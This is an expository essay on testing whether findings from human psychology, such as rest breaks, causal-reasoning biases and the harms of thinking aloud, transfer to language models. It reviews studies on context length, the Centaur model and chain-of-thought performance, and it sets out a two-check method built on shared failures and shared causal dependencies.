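# When Does a Finding from Human Psychology Apply to an AI System? Testing for a Shared Failure and Shared Causes

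## The question and the two checks

Engineers and researchers now apply findings about how people remember, reason, tire and change their minds to artificial intelligence. They apply them mostly to language models, the neural networks that predict text and underlie systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model to think aloud because thinking aloud helps students. They remind it of common biases before it judges a job application, and some hope that the right training will give it a good character, much as a good upbringing might give a child one. Some of these attempts work and others fail, and a general resemblance between people and models is a poor guide to which will work. It is more useful to check two things: whether the model goes wrong in the way that the human principle explains or corrects, and whether it has whatever makes the principle work in people.

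Rest breaks are a small example. In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its rare double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews later research, including evidence that rest periods fully or partly restore performance.

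Language models also do worse as the amount of text in a job grows. In *LEAPS* (2026), a set of tests with long inputs, scores fell by as much as 80% when the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) use "cognitive fatigue" to describe how small models drift into repetition over a long output, though they say the term is an analogy and not a claim about cognition or experience.

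A break helps a tired radar operator but not the model, which starts its next answer from the same text however long it waits. Shortening the text does help the model. So the two seem to share the failure, but a break works only because something in a person recovers away from the task, and the model has nothing like that.

A mechanism is the set of parts and processes whose interaction produces an effect. Here, it is whatever in a person runs down or turns away during a long watch and comes back afterwards. A failure mode is a specific, repeatable way of going wrong. A description of one should give the conditions under which it appears and what the errors look like. For example, "misses more and more rare signals over the first half hour" is specific enough, but "gets tired" is too vague. A causal dependency is a condition that the mechanism needs, so that removing or changing it removes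 or changes the effect. For example, time away from the task is a causal dependency of the rest break.

Transfer, finally, means that a principle established in people also holds in an AI system, and for the same reasons. The reasons matter. Suppose a chatbot did better after lunch because its software had deleted half the conversation in the meantime. Nobody should then conclude that rest helps chatbots, and the advice would stop working as soon as the software kept the whole conversation. (Philosophers of science call the general problem extrapolation, and meet it whenever someone carries a result from mice to people.)

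### How developers make a language model

Developers first pretrain a language model by running a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well. The resulting model can continue almost any piece of writing. It has learned grammar and facts, and it was also trained on a great deal of text by and about people, including psychology textbooks. In post-training, developers turn this model into an assistant, for instance by training it on requests paired with good answers or by using people's ratings of its answers to adjust the weights. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, even when the model is used in conversations.

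The model does have a context window during a conversation. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines this as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The page compares the window to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. It also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, which engineers call context rot.

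Part of the reason may be how the network divides its attention. Before it produces a token, it gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. A token with score s receives e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the tokens in the window. Suppose the token holding the answer scores 5 and a thousand irrelevant tokens score −5 each. The answer then gets about 96% of the attention. If one misleading token also scores 5, the answer's share drops to about 49%. A real model runs many such calculations in parallel, so this example is simplified, but it explains why a little misleading text might do more damage than a lot of irrelevant text.

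Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each written step joins the context and can influence the tokens that follow, so the model can use a partial result in later steps. Users once had to ask for this, but many newer models do it by default. More reasoning does not always help. On the longer inputs in *LEAPS*, reasoning models sometimes improved when their output limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and then levelled off.

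### The procedure

An investigator can turn the two opening questions into six steps:

1. State the human finding and confirm that it replicates.
2. Name the failure that it explains or corrects.
3. List what the human mechanism depends on.
4. Run the failure check: does the AI system show the same failure mode, under the same conditions and with the same pattern of errors?
5. Run the dependency check: does the AI system have the causal dependencies, and does changing them change the effect as it does in people?
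6. Predict a new result and test it.

Even a familiar finding, such as the benefit of rest breaks, needs the replication step. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the decline in performance does not always appear, and cite a study of mammogram readers that found none. In *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, students did as well on the second fifty questions of a long exam as on the first fifty, and on one of three exams they did better. The evidence that breaks help is also mixed. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of very short breaks, found that people felt more vigorous and less tired by about a third of a standard deviation, but the gain in performance was 0.16 of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from zero.

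Longer breaks seem to help more. In *Model of cognitive dynamics predicts performance on standardized tests*, a large group of people answering practice questions online became less accurate as a session went on, and their accuracy recovered after prolonged breaks. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, a 15-minute rest made reactions faster immediately afterwards, but the benefit had gone by the end of the session. An investigator can therefore fairly try to carry over only a modest finding to an AI system, that long work lowers performance on many tasks and a break of some minutes restores part of it for a while.

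The relevant failure is that observers miss more rare signals the longer they spend on the task. Most of this increase happens early in the watch, and part of it seems to come from observers becoming more cautious about reporting a signal, rather than less able to see it.

Psychologists disagree about what the remedy depends on. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues, 2022) sorts the theories into two families. In resource models, work drains a reserve and rest refills it. In satiation models, aversion to the task builds up and distance from the task brings relief. This case doesn't require settling the dispute, because both families assume a state that the person carries from one moment to the next and that changes during the pause. Both also require the person to let go of the task, since waiting while on alert does not count as rest.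 For other findings, the causes are less clear. Nobody has a full list of what a good upbringing depends on, for example, so the argument there has to rely on what an outsider can vary.

The online note *Human writing structures transfer to LLMs because failure modes overlap* already recommends the failure check for writing conventions. It advises asking, before imposing a convention on a model, what failure the convention prevents in people and whether the model commits that failure. For example, a scheme that separates evidence from the reasoning built on it helps writers who mix the two, and models mix them too.

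For rest breaks, the outcome depends on how closely one compares people and models. Both become less accurate as the task gets longer, but the details begin to differ. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a long text and asked small models for the code. When the rest of the text consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion weights still gave the right code 96 to 100% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was sentences of the same form as the hidden one, its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21%. This drop is hard to interpret because dozens of the added sentences could give other codes for the same river and nothing marked the right one, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The high accuracy with the other fillers is hard to reconcile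 with fatigue, since one family of theories holds that monotony is what wears human observers down, and 32,000 tokens of the same sentence is extremely monotonous.

Results on reasoning tasks make the answer less clear. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the facts of a problem and its question. At 30,000 tokens, one small model could still recite the relevant text word for word in 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy had dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank spaces, and when the researchers hid the filler from the model's attention altogether. Liu disputes that the hidden-filler result proves length alone is to blame, because hiding filler leaves the model with long gaps in position of a kind it never meets in training. When Liu hid the filler in the search for the code, this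 lowered performance by 46 percentage points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it at all. The objection does not undermine the evidence from blank spaces, at least for reasoning. A strict investigator would call the failure check mixed, and a lenient one would pass it.

The dependency check settles the question either way. In people, the lengths of both the work and the pause matter. *Dissipation of reactive inhibition is sufficient to explain post-rest improvements* reports an experiment in which people worked at a motor task for 10 or 30 seconds at a time, with pauses of 10 or 30 seconds. Both lengths affected how much people improved after a later rest.

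The pause changes nothing inside a model. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model between messages as standing by without computation. Elapsed time can affect the model only through the text, from a time stamp or an estimate based on the number of tokens. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, explains that the interface keeps no state by default, so the programmer sends the whole conversation again with every request. If the same request is sent now and again tomorrow morning, the network receives identical input and, with fixed weights, gives identical odds for every possible answer.

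Models misjudge whether their information is out of date. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an assistant should look something up again after a given delay, and compared their answers with the models' choices. The models did about as well as guessing (50%) without time stamps, and the best model scored below 65% with them.

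Changing the contents of the context window has a large effect. Du and colleagues had a model first copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy alone, much as if the user had opened a new chat. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised one small model's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7%. The copying itself seems to account for only a little of that gain, since accuracy also rose from 70.6 to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove. Anthropic similarly recommends compaction for long conversations, which replaces earlier text with a summary. Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) do use the term "model fatigue" in *Chatsparent*, but the remedies they offer are to reset the model's attention, change how it picks its words or have it stop and check itself, and do not include waiting.

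The principle about rest breaks does not transfer to models, even if one calls a fresh chat the model's rest break. A person on a break needs time and keeps the task in mind, whereas a model needs no time but has to lose part of the text. Someone who knew only the human finding would have advised waiting, and would have had no reason to advise deleting text, because the case for deleting comes from experiments on models.

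The final step is to make a new prediction, because an explanation built after the fact will fit the facts it was built from. If a model's decline depends on what is in its context window and not on how long it has been working, then splitting a long input among several copies of the model should help, even though no copy rests. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) predicts this for tasks that don't require combining information from the whole input. Splitting should help less with tracking a changing state, where each step depends on the one before. Fatigue would not obviously explain that difference.

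If rival text causes errors by drawing attention away from the right sentence, the share of attention left on that sentence should predict errors better than length does. Liu also tested this, in 126,473 trials on five models. The share of attention explained 35 to 58% of the variation in a measure of error, while length explained 2 to 8%. But in texts without a contradictory code, the share explained only 2 to 10%, and Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so the results support this explanation but don't prove it.

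### Why a model might resemble a person at all

A model and a person differ in almost every physical respect, so any similarity in their behaviour needs an explanation. There are three main possible explanations.

One is imitation, where the model reproduces a human pattern because the pattern, or a description of it, was in its training text. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to questions, and models gave shorter answers. The models were under no time pressure, so the wording alone caused the change, whether because people in a hurry write shorter answers or because post-training had taught the models to be brief with users in a hurry. Similarly, telling a model that it has just had a nap might well change its answers, and the cause would be the sentence about the nap. Any test that only describes a human remedy to a model has this problem.

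A person and an AI system can also fail in similar ways because the task makes similar demands on them, even if nothing inside them is similar. The contradictory river codes are a clear example. A person who read fifty different codes for one river would also do badly, because the text does not contain enough information to settle which is right. Such a failure is therefore very weak evidence about whoever is trying to solve the problem.

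People and models may also have similar limits. A model's attention weights must add up to one, and several theories of human vigilance assume a fixed stock of attention that drifts from the task to other thoughts. The similarity is suggestive, but "attention" refers to a sum over scores in models and a poorly understood brain state in people. Limits also often differ outright. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out that a model's context can hold far more than human memory. Before running their tests, they used such differences to predict which human troubles with verbal thinking should and should not reappear in models.

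The source of a shared failure matters because it affects when the likeness will last. A failure that comes from the task should appear in any system that attempts that task. One that comes from a shared limit should fade when engineers lift the limit, and one that comes from imitation may change with the training text or even with the wording of a question. Several sources can operate at once, and investigators can rarely separate them with a single score, so they also look for signatures, patterns of error that one mechanism produces and the others do not.

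## What each check can and cannot show

Investigators look for signatures because many processes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a pupil and a computer program both get 80% on a test of long multiplication. The scores alone don't show whether they multiply the same way. If nearly all the pupil's mistakes are forgotten carries, while the program mostly goes wrong on the longest numbers, they probably use different methods.

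In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this a many-to-one mapping problem. It complicates comparisons of people with animals as much as with machines. A common approach, success-testing, tests whether an animal or a machine can solve a problem. They recommend signature-testing instead, which focuses on errors, biases and other patterns in how the animal or machine handles information. The failure check takes the same approach.

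Even a good signature may be weak evidence of a shared cause if the system could have learned it by imitation. Forgotten carries would be good evidence that a program multiplies as the pupil does, unless its developers had trained it on thousands of pupils' homework. Developers of language models have done something similar by training them on large amounts of human writing.

### How imitation weakens a match

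Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It turns a prior probability that a person and a model share a mechanism into a new probability, once an investigator has found that their errors match:

P(shared | match) = P(match | shared) × P(shared) / [P(match | shared) × P(shared) + P(match | not shared) × P(not shared)]

Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that a model shares the mechanism behind a human error. The model's errors will match the human ones 90% of the time if it does, and 10% of the time, by coincidence, if it doesn't. A match then raises the probability of a shared mechanism to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Now suppose the training text describes the human pattern, so that a model without the mechanism would still show it 60% of the time. The same match then raises the probability from 20% to only 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%.

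Imitation weakens the evidence from a mismatch much less than the evidence from a match. If the errors don't match, the probability of a shared mechanism falls from 0.2 to about 0.03 without imitation and to about 0.06 with it. The failure check is therefore better at ruling out a shared mechanism than at establishing one. This depends on the assumption that a model with the mechanism would show the human pattern 90% of the time. If post-training might have hidden the pattern, reducing that figure to 60%, a mismatch without imitation lowers the probability only to about 0.1.

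Collecting more signatures helps if they are independent. Two independent matches, each as informative as the one in the first calculation, would raise the probability to 0.95. But a textbook chapter on a bias typically describes all its well-known features together, so a model that imitates one may well imitate the rest. It is better to look for a signature that the training text could not have supplied, or to remove the familiar content from a well-known task.

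### A task with the familiar content removed

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tried the second approach on judgements about causes. Their tasks use a collider, a structure in which two independent causes share one effect. For example, rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. Someone who sees a wet lawn should think rain fairly likely, but less likely after learning that the sprinkler was on, which is called explaining away. Someone who doesn't know whether the lawn is wet should not change their estimate of rain after learning about the sprinkler. Changing it is called a Markov violation.

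When two independent causes can produce the same effect, learning that one occurred should reduce belief in the other, a pattern called explaining away. People tend to explain away too little. They also tend to commit Markov violations, treating the independent causes as related. In one study, 48 undergraduates answered 11 kinds of question set in stories about the weather, the economy or society. Learning of the second cause lowered their belief in the first by only about 10 percentage points. Dettki and colleagues later put the same questions to more than twenty language models. Most explained away more strongly than the students and treated the two causes as independent.

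They then replaced the meaningful names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so that a model could not use what it had learned about interest rates or storms. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in almost the same pattern as before, while smaller and older ones changed more. Training on human text evidently does not pass on every human bias. The 60% in the calculation above must therefore be estimated separately for each finding, and it should be higher for a bias well known enough to have a name.

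The control uses random names to remove a problem's content, but it leaves the form, and a model could have learned from statistics textbooks how to solve problems of that form. Nobody gave people the version with random names, so it is unknown whether they would still show the bias.

People's weak explaining away looks like a bias, but it may be partly reasonable. Dettki and colleagues summarise each set of answers with a formula in which the probability of the effect is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) when both causes are present. The m's are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. A factor drops out when its cause is absent. Suppose the effect has occurred and each cause had even odds beforehand. With invented values of 0.8 for each strength and 0.1 for b, belief in the first cause should be 35 points lower when the second is known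 to be present than when it is known to be absent. With 0.4 for all three, the difference should be only 6 or 7 points. So a person who assumes that lawns get wet for many reasons should explain away weakly. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions did not specify whether unmentioned causes counted. The same assumption doesn't explain the Markov violations, as long as the unmentioned causes are independent of the two named ones, so these violations are a better sign of a human-like bias.

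When the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the prompts, many models explained away less and Markov violations became more common, though still less common than in people. This made the models' answers more like those of the students, who had not been given irrelevant sentences. An investigator who had tested models only on prompts with irrelevant sentences might have reported a shared bias.

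### Centaur and its critics

The collider study compares one narrow pattern in detail, whereas the developers of Centaur, a language model, tried to match human behaviour across as many experiments as possible. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how they made it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain text, with lines such as "You press <<C>> and get –8 points". The transcripts cover more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The developers then trained a small set of added weights to predict each choice from the text before it.

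In all but one of the experiments compared, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than specialised psychological models did. Accuracy was measured by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person chose. Centaur averaged 0.44, the specialised models 0.56 and unmodified Llama 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur also outperformed Llama when the cover story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, when a gambling task gained a third option, and on logic problems of a kind absent from its training.

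This match is impressive, and much broader than most failure checks would demand. But Centaur saw each person's earlier choices, and people tend to repeat themselves. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the information about the task from the history of choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the text contained no information about the task, and it underperformed on other tasks when they removed the history.

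Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and on two when they left only the list of keys that people had pressed. When they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, Centaur still predicted roughly what the participants had done. They conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions.

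That conclusion seems too strong. The text after the false order still recorded a real person's choices, so a careful human reader would also have expected that person to keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. The result with only the key presses is more troubling, because it shows how much of a good fit can come from habits that have little to do with the psychology a task was designed to measure.

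Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often, until the odds silently reverse. A program that always predicts "the same again" will be right about most of a player's choices. If the program plays the game itself, it sticks with the first machine forever. When Centaur played, some runs did exactly this and others switched back and forth as if at random. Unmodified Llama, which was worse at prediction, adapted to the reversal in a more natural way. (The standard of comparison in this game was a simple mathematical learner and not a group of people.)

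In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had run the same game and reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. The two teams looked at different statistics, which may explain the disagreement and shows how easily a match can depend on the choice of measure. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by continuing to use an old rule and by failing to stick with the right one.

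Other critics looked at dependencies. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. According to a news report in Science (2025), critics noted that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Such differences affect which human findings transfer. For example, people remember a phone number better if they break it into groups, and the usual explanation is that short-term memory holds only a few items at once. Centaur's success at predicting choices would give no reason to expect grouping to help a system without that limit.

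*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that the same method would fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a mind had produced them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted an artificial agent's responses with only 35% accuracy, against 64% for human responses. But that result shows what the training data contained, so it does not answer an objection to the method. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that anyone who infers human-like cognition from matching outputs assumes that only the outputs matter, and should defend that assumption.

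Psychologists can still use Centaur's accurate predictions to identify choices that their own theories should be able to explain, and Binz and colleagues present it as a first step towards a theory. More transparent models may be able to match its accuracy. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a later system called GeCCo had a language model write explicit psychological models as computer code, and these predicted people's behaviour at least as well as Centaur did.

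### Carrying a result to an unlike system

Biologists face the same problem when they test drugs and poisons on animals. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued in *Brute Science* (1996) that animal experiments support direct conclusions about people only if the animals and people have no causally relevant differences. They thought this condition would usually fail, since species evolved different ways of performing similar biological functions. Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects in children, but mice and rats largely resist this effect. LaFollette and Shanks did accept animal experiments as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in people.

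A language model differs from a person far more than a mouse does, so their argument is stronger for models. It would at least justify using psychology as a source of ideas to test on models. But few useful extrapolations in medicine would meet the standard of "no causally relevant differences."

Daniel Steel proposed a more workable one in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He suggests learning the mechanism in one system and then comparing the other with it at the stages where they are most likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that often causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. Liver enzymes turn the poison into a reactive form, other enzymes make some of it harmless, and the rest damages DNA. Mice neutralize much more of it than rats do. Researchers can measure these stages in human tissue without giving anyone the poison, and people resemble rats more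 than mice in the relevant ways.

Steel argues that a partial comparison can be enough to show that two systems work alike. This answers the objection that the method is circular because it seems to require knowing the mechanism in both systems, when someone who already knew how a poison acts in people would have no need to study rats. If everything that matters has to pass through a late stage, such as damage to DNA, then any important earlier difference will show up at that stage. This works only if no other route bypasses it.

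The rest-break case avoided the circle in a similar way, because it needed no full theory of human attention or of neural networks. AI researchers also have an advantage over toxicologists, because they can usually run the experiment on the target itself. If they only want to know whether a trick helps one model on one task, they should just try it. The human finding is useful for predicting what will happen in situations nobody has tried, which is why the six-step procedure ends with a new prediction.

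Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl, who study causal inference, worked out when such predictions follow mathematically. In the simplest case, their transport formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is an outcome, do(x) means that someone applies treatment x rather than observing it, and z is a circumstance that affects how well the treatment works. The star marks the new population. The formula weights the old population's result at each value of z by how common that value is in the new population.

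Suppose a checklist helps people find errors in contracts (all the numbers here are invented). It raises the share of errors they find from 85 to 90% in routine contracts and from 30 to 50% in unusual ones. If 80% of their contracts are routine, the overall share rises from 74 to 82%. Now suppose only 30% of an AI system's contracts are routine. The formula predicts that the system will find 46.5% of the errors without the checklist and 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50, or 62%, with it. That is a gain of 15.5 points, almost twice the 8-point gain for people.

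This prediction assumes that success at each value of z, with and without the checklist, is the same in both systems. But the checklist may help people with unusual contracts by stopping them from rushing, and the system may never rush. If the system gains nothing on those contracts, the total benefit drops to 1.5 points. The assumption can be reasonable for two groups of people, such as residents of two cities who differ mainly in age, but whether it holds for a person and a language model is the question in dispute. The formula can't replace the dependency check, but it shows what the check needs to establish, which is that the treatment has the same effect on both systems in each kind of case. Similar overall scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

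### The four outcomes

The two checks together give four possible results:

| | The AI system has the dependencies | The AI system lacks the dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| **It shows the failure** | Try the human remedy, and expect it to stop working where it stops working in people | The human finding gives no reason to use the remedy; look for the system's own causes |
| **It does not show the failure** | There is nothing to correct yet; look for a missing condition or something that hides the failure | Drop the principle for this system |

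Rest breaks belong in the top right. A trial might still show that a remedy there helps for an unrelated reason, but that would not mean the human finding had transferred.

A result in the bottom left is surprising, because a system with everything that produces a failure should fail. Either the list of dependencies is incomplete or something is masking the failure. For instance, post-training might have taught a model to avoid the best-known examples of a bias. The investigator should then try unfamiliar examples and harder conditions before concluding that the model doesn't have the bias.

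The table describes the extremes, but both checks often give mixed results. A model might show only part of a human pattern, or its behavior might depend on only some of the same conditions. A small trial is then more sensible than a firm conclusion.

### Objections to the checks

Some scientists would object that the failure check shouldn't count until the dependency check is complete. They argue that people readily see minds in machines, so behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability unless some theory gives a reason to expect it. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) calls this argument the overattribution heuristic and finds it in well-known criticisms of language models. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for example, doubt that success on language tests shows understanding, because the models' words aren't connected to the things they refer to.

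Rushing argues that the heuristic has an absurd consequence when stated in terms of probabilities. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose an AI can understand language only if its words are grounded in the world, and the probability that they are is 0.5. If they are grounded, the probability that it understands is 0.4, so the overall probability of understanding is 0.2. The heuristic allows success on a test to count as evidence once grounding is known, so suppose success raises the 0.4 to 0.8. But the heuristic also requires that success alone leave the overall probability at 0.2. Both can be true only if success lowers the probability of grounding from 0.5 to 0.25. Failing the test would then be evidence that the system's words are grounded.

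So behaviour must count as some evidence before anyone knows the mechanism. Rushing also rejects a weaker heuristic, on which behaviour counts only a little. Rushing argues that its defenders must either run into the same absurdity or believe that sophisticated behaviour is very common. For language models, however, the second option is not much of a problem, because training on human text makes sophisticated behaviour common in systems that may lack the human mechanism. In the earlier calculation, a match that imitation could explain still raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.27. That small increase follows from Bayes' rule, without any special ban on behavioural evidence.

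Investigators can also get almost any answer from the dependency check by choosing how to describe the dependencies. If they say that thinking aloud "depends on a larynx", no language model will pass, and if they say that it "depends on processing information", every pocket calculator will. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the steps it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer critics who point out that solving the same problem doesn't establish that two systems use the same steps or parts. They accept that finding the right level of abstraction is important work, but they think the gap is narrower than it looks, and mention research that relates details of language models' design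 to theories of human working memory.

Experiments on people can partly settle how to describe a dependency, because the description should be no more detailed than the experiments require. People can think aloud in sign language, so the larynx doesn't belong on the list of dependencies. Processing information doesn't belong there either, because no experiment can remove it and leave a person to study. For rest breaks, the right description was a state that changes during a pause, which is vague about the brain but precise enough to give a clear answer for a model. When the human experiments don't favour one description over another, an investigator should report the result under each rather than pick the one that gives the more welcome answer.

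The checks also can't reveal a failure that people don't have, because they begin with a human finding. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues looked for such failures by starting from how developers train language models. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the corresponding figures were 97% and 53%.

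GPT-4 is now an old model, and McCoy and colleagues tested it mostly without a chain of thought, which they note can raise accuracy substantially. They claimed only that some cases are harder than others for a model, not that models can't do them. Their finding is still a good example of what a list of human failures would miss. A person decoding the cipher letter by letter might find a familiar sentence somewhat easier to guess, but reading a psychology textbook would not have led anyone to test a computer for this. The idea came from looking at how the model was trained. Someone deciding whether a model is fit for a job therefore needs a second list of possible failures, based on how its developers made it, because a model that passes every test on the human list may still fail in other ways.

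## Tasks on which thinking aloud makes people worse

A list of human failures misses some of a model's weaknesses, but it can reveal others that engineers were not looking for. Engineers usually expect a chain of thought to help, and it often does, especially in mathematics and symbolic puzzles. On some other tasks it lowers accuracy, and nobody had found a pattern that predicted which ones. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues looked for one in psychology. They chose six kinds of task on which psychologists had reported that thinking in words makes people do worse, adapted a well-known experiment of each kind, and had models answer with and without writing out their reasoning first.

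The researchers expected thinking aloud to harm models' performance where the harm in people seemed to come from language itself or from a habit of jumping to general rules, because models learn from human language and may share both. They expected it less where the harm in people came from a limit that models lack. The study is therefore an unusually direct test of the dependency check.

GPT-4o and two Claude models were tested on all six tasks. Each cell shows the result without a chain of thought, followed by the result with one.

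| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars (% correct) | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Face recognition (% correct) | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Labels with exceptions (passes needed, fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Logical inconsistency, one of three datasets (% correct) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 67.5 |
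| Tilting cups (% correct) | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choosing an apartment, hardest version (% correct) | 47 → 45 | 35 → 50 | 50 → 62 |

### Artificial grammars

An artificial grammar is a small set of rules for stringing letters together. It works like a map of one-way streets, each labelled with a letter, where any route from the entrance to the exit spells a valid string. People who study enough valid strings become fairly good at recognising new ones, though they can't say how they do it. Fallshore and Schooler reported in 1993 that people who had to put their thinking into words did worse. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people generalise a statistical pattern better when they don't describe it, and that describing it pushes them towards a definite rule. However, only some studies find harm when experimenters tell people to look for rules.

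To test the models, the researchers generated 100 new grammars. They gave a model 15 valid strings and had it judge a new one, which was either valid or had one letter changed. Of the eight models tested both with and without a chain of thought, seven did worse with it, although three of the four Llama models lost only about two points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Liu and colleagues point out that both of its scores were below Claude 3 Opus's score without a chain of thought, but that doesn't explain why reasoning didn't lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

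One of GPT-4o's mistakes looks very much like the human one. It wrote that all the example strings were seven letters long, when nine of the fifteen were shorter, and then rejected a valid six-letter string for missing a letter. When the researchers simplified the grammars by shrinking the map from six points to four, thinking aloud still lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 66.5%. With three points, GPT-4o got everything right with or without thinking aloud.

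Looking for the wrong kind of rule probably doesn't fully explain the model's trouble. When the researchers told GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, which are informative in these grammars, its accuracy with reasoning rose to 68.4%, still far below its score when answering directly.

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a second cause that has little to do with rules. Written reasoning puts distance between the examples in a prompt and the answer. They gave 16 models nine sets of problems that require working out a pattern from examples, and direct answers beat chain of thought by about 5 points on average. They then had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer, though on two of the datasets the filler did less damage than real reasoning. When they moved the model's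 reasoning in front of the examples, accuracy recovered substantially but still fell short of direct answering, so some of the harm also comes from what the model writes.

A person might also forget the examples while talking, but psychologists can control for this by giving a comparison group another task for the same amount of time, as they did in the face experiment below. Liu and colleagues compared a chain of thought with an immediate answer, so their grammar result can't separate the two causes. The failure check is mostly positive here, and the dependency check is half done.

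The result has at least led to a new prediction that if written reasoning makes a model rely less on statistical associations, it should also weaken biases that rest on them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) started from this idea and found a selective reduction in such biases.

### Faces

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. After 20 minutes on another task, some described the robber's face for five minutes while others did something unrelated. All then tried to pick the robber out of eight similar faces. Of those who had described him, 38% succeeded, compared with 64% of the rest. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

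Describing a person does make people worse at recognizing him, but the size of the effect depends on timing. In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), describing the robber right after the video lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, and describing him 20 minutes later lowered them by 16. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that the original drops were 22 to 25 points and that the 4-point figure came from 31 laboratories. Schooler (2014) himself called the effect "sometimes difficult to replicate", and *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a person sometimes helps recognition.

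People seem to recognise a face by how its parts relate to each other, but they describe it one feature at a time. According to *Remembering Social Events*, most research suggests that describing a face puts people into a detail-oriented way of looking that carries over to the line-up, and that the stored memory need not change. On that account, people recognise the face less well because they are still attending to its separate features.

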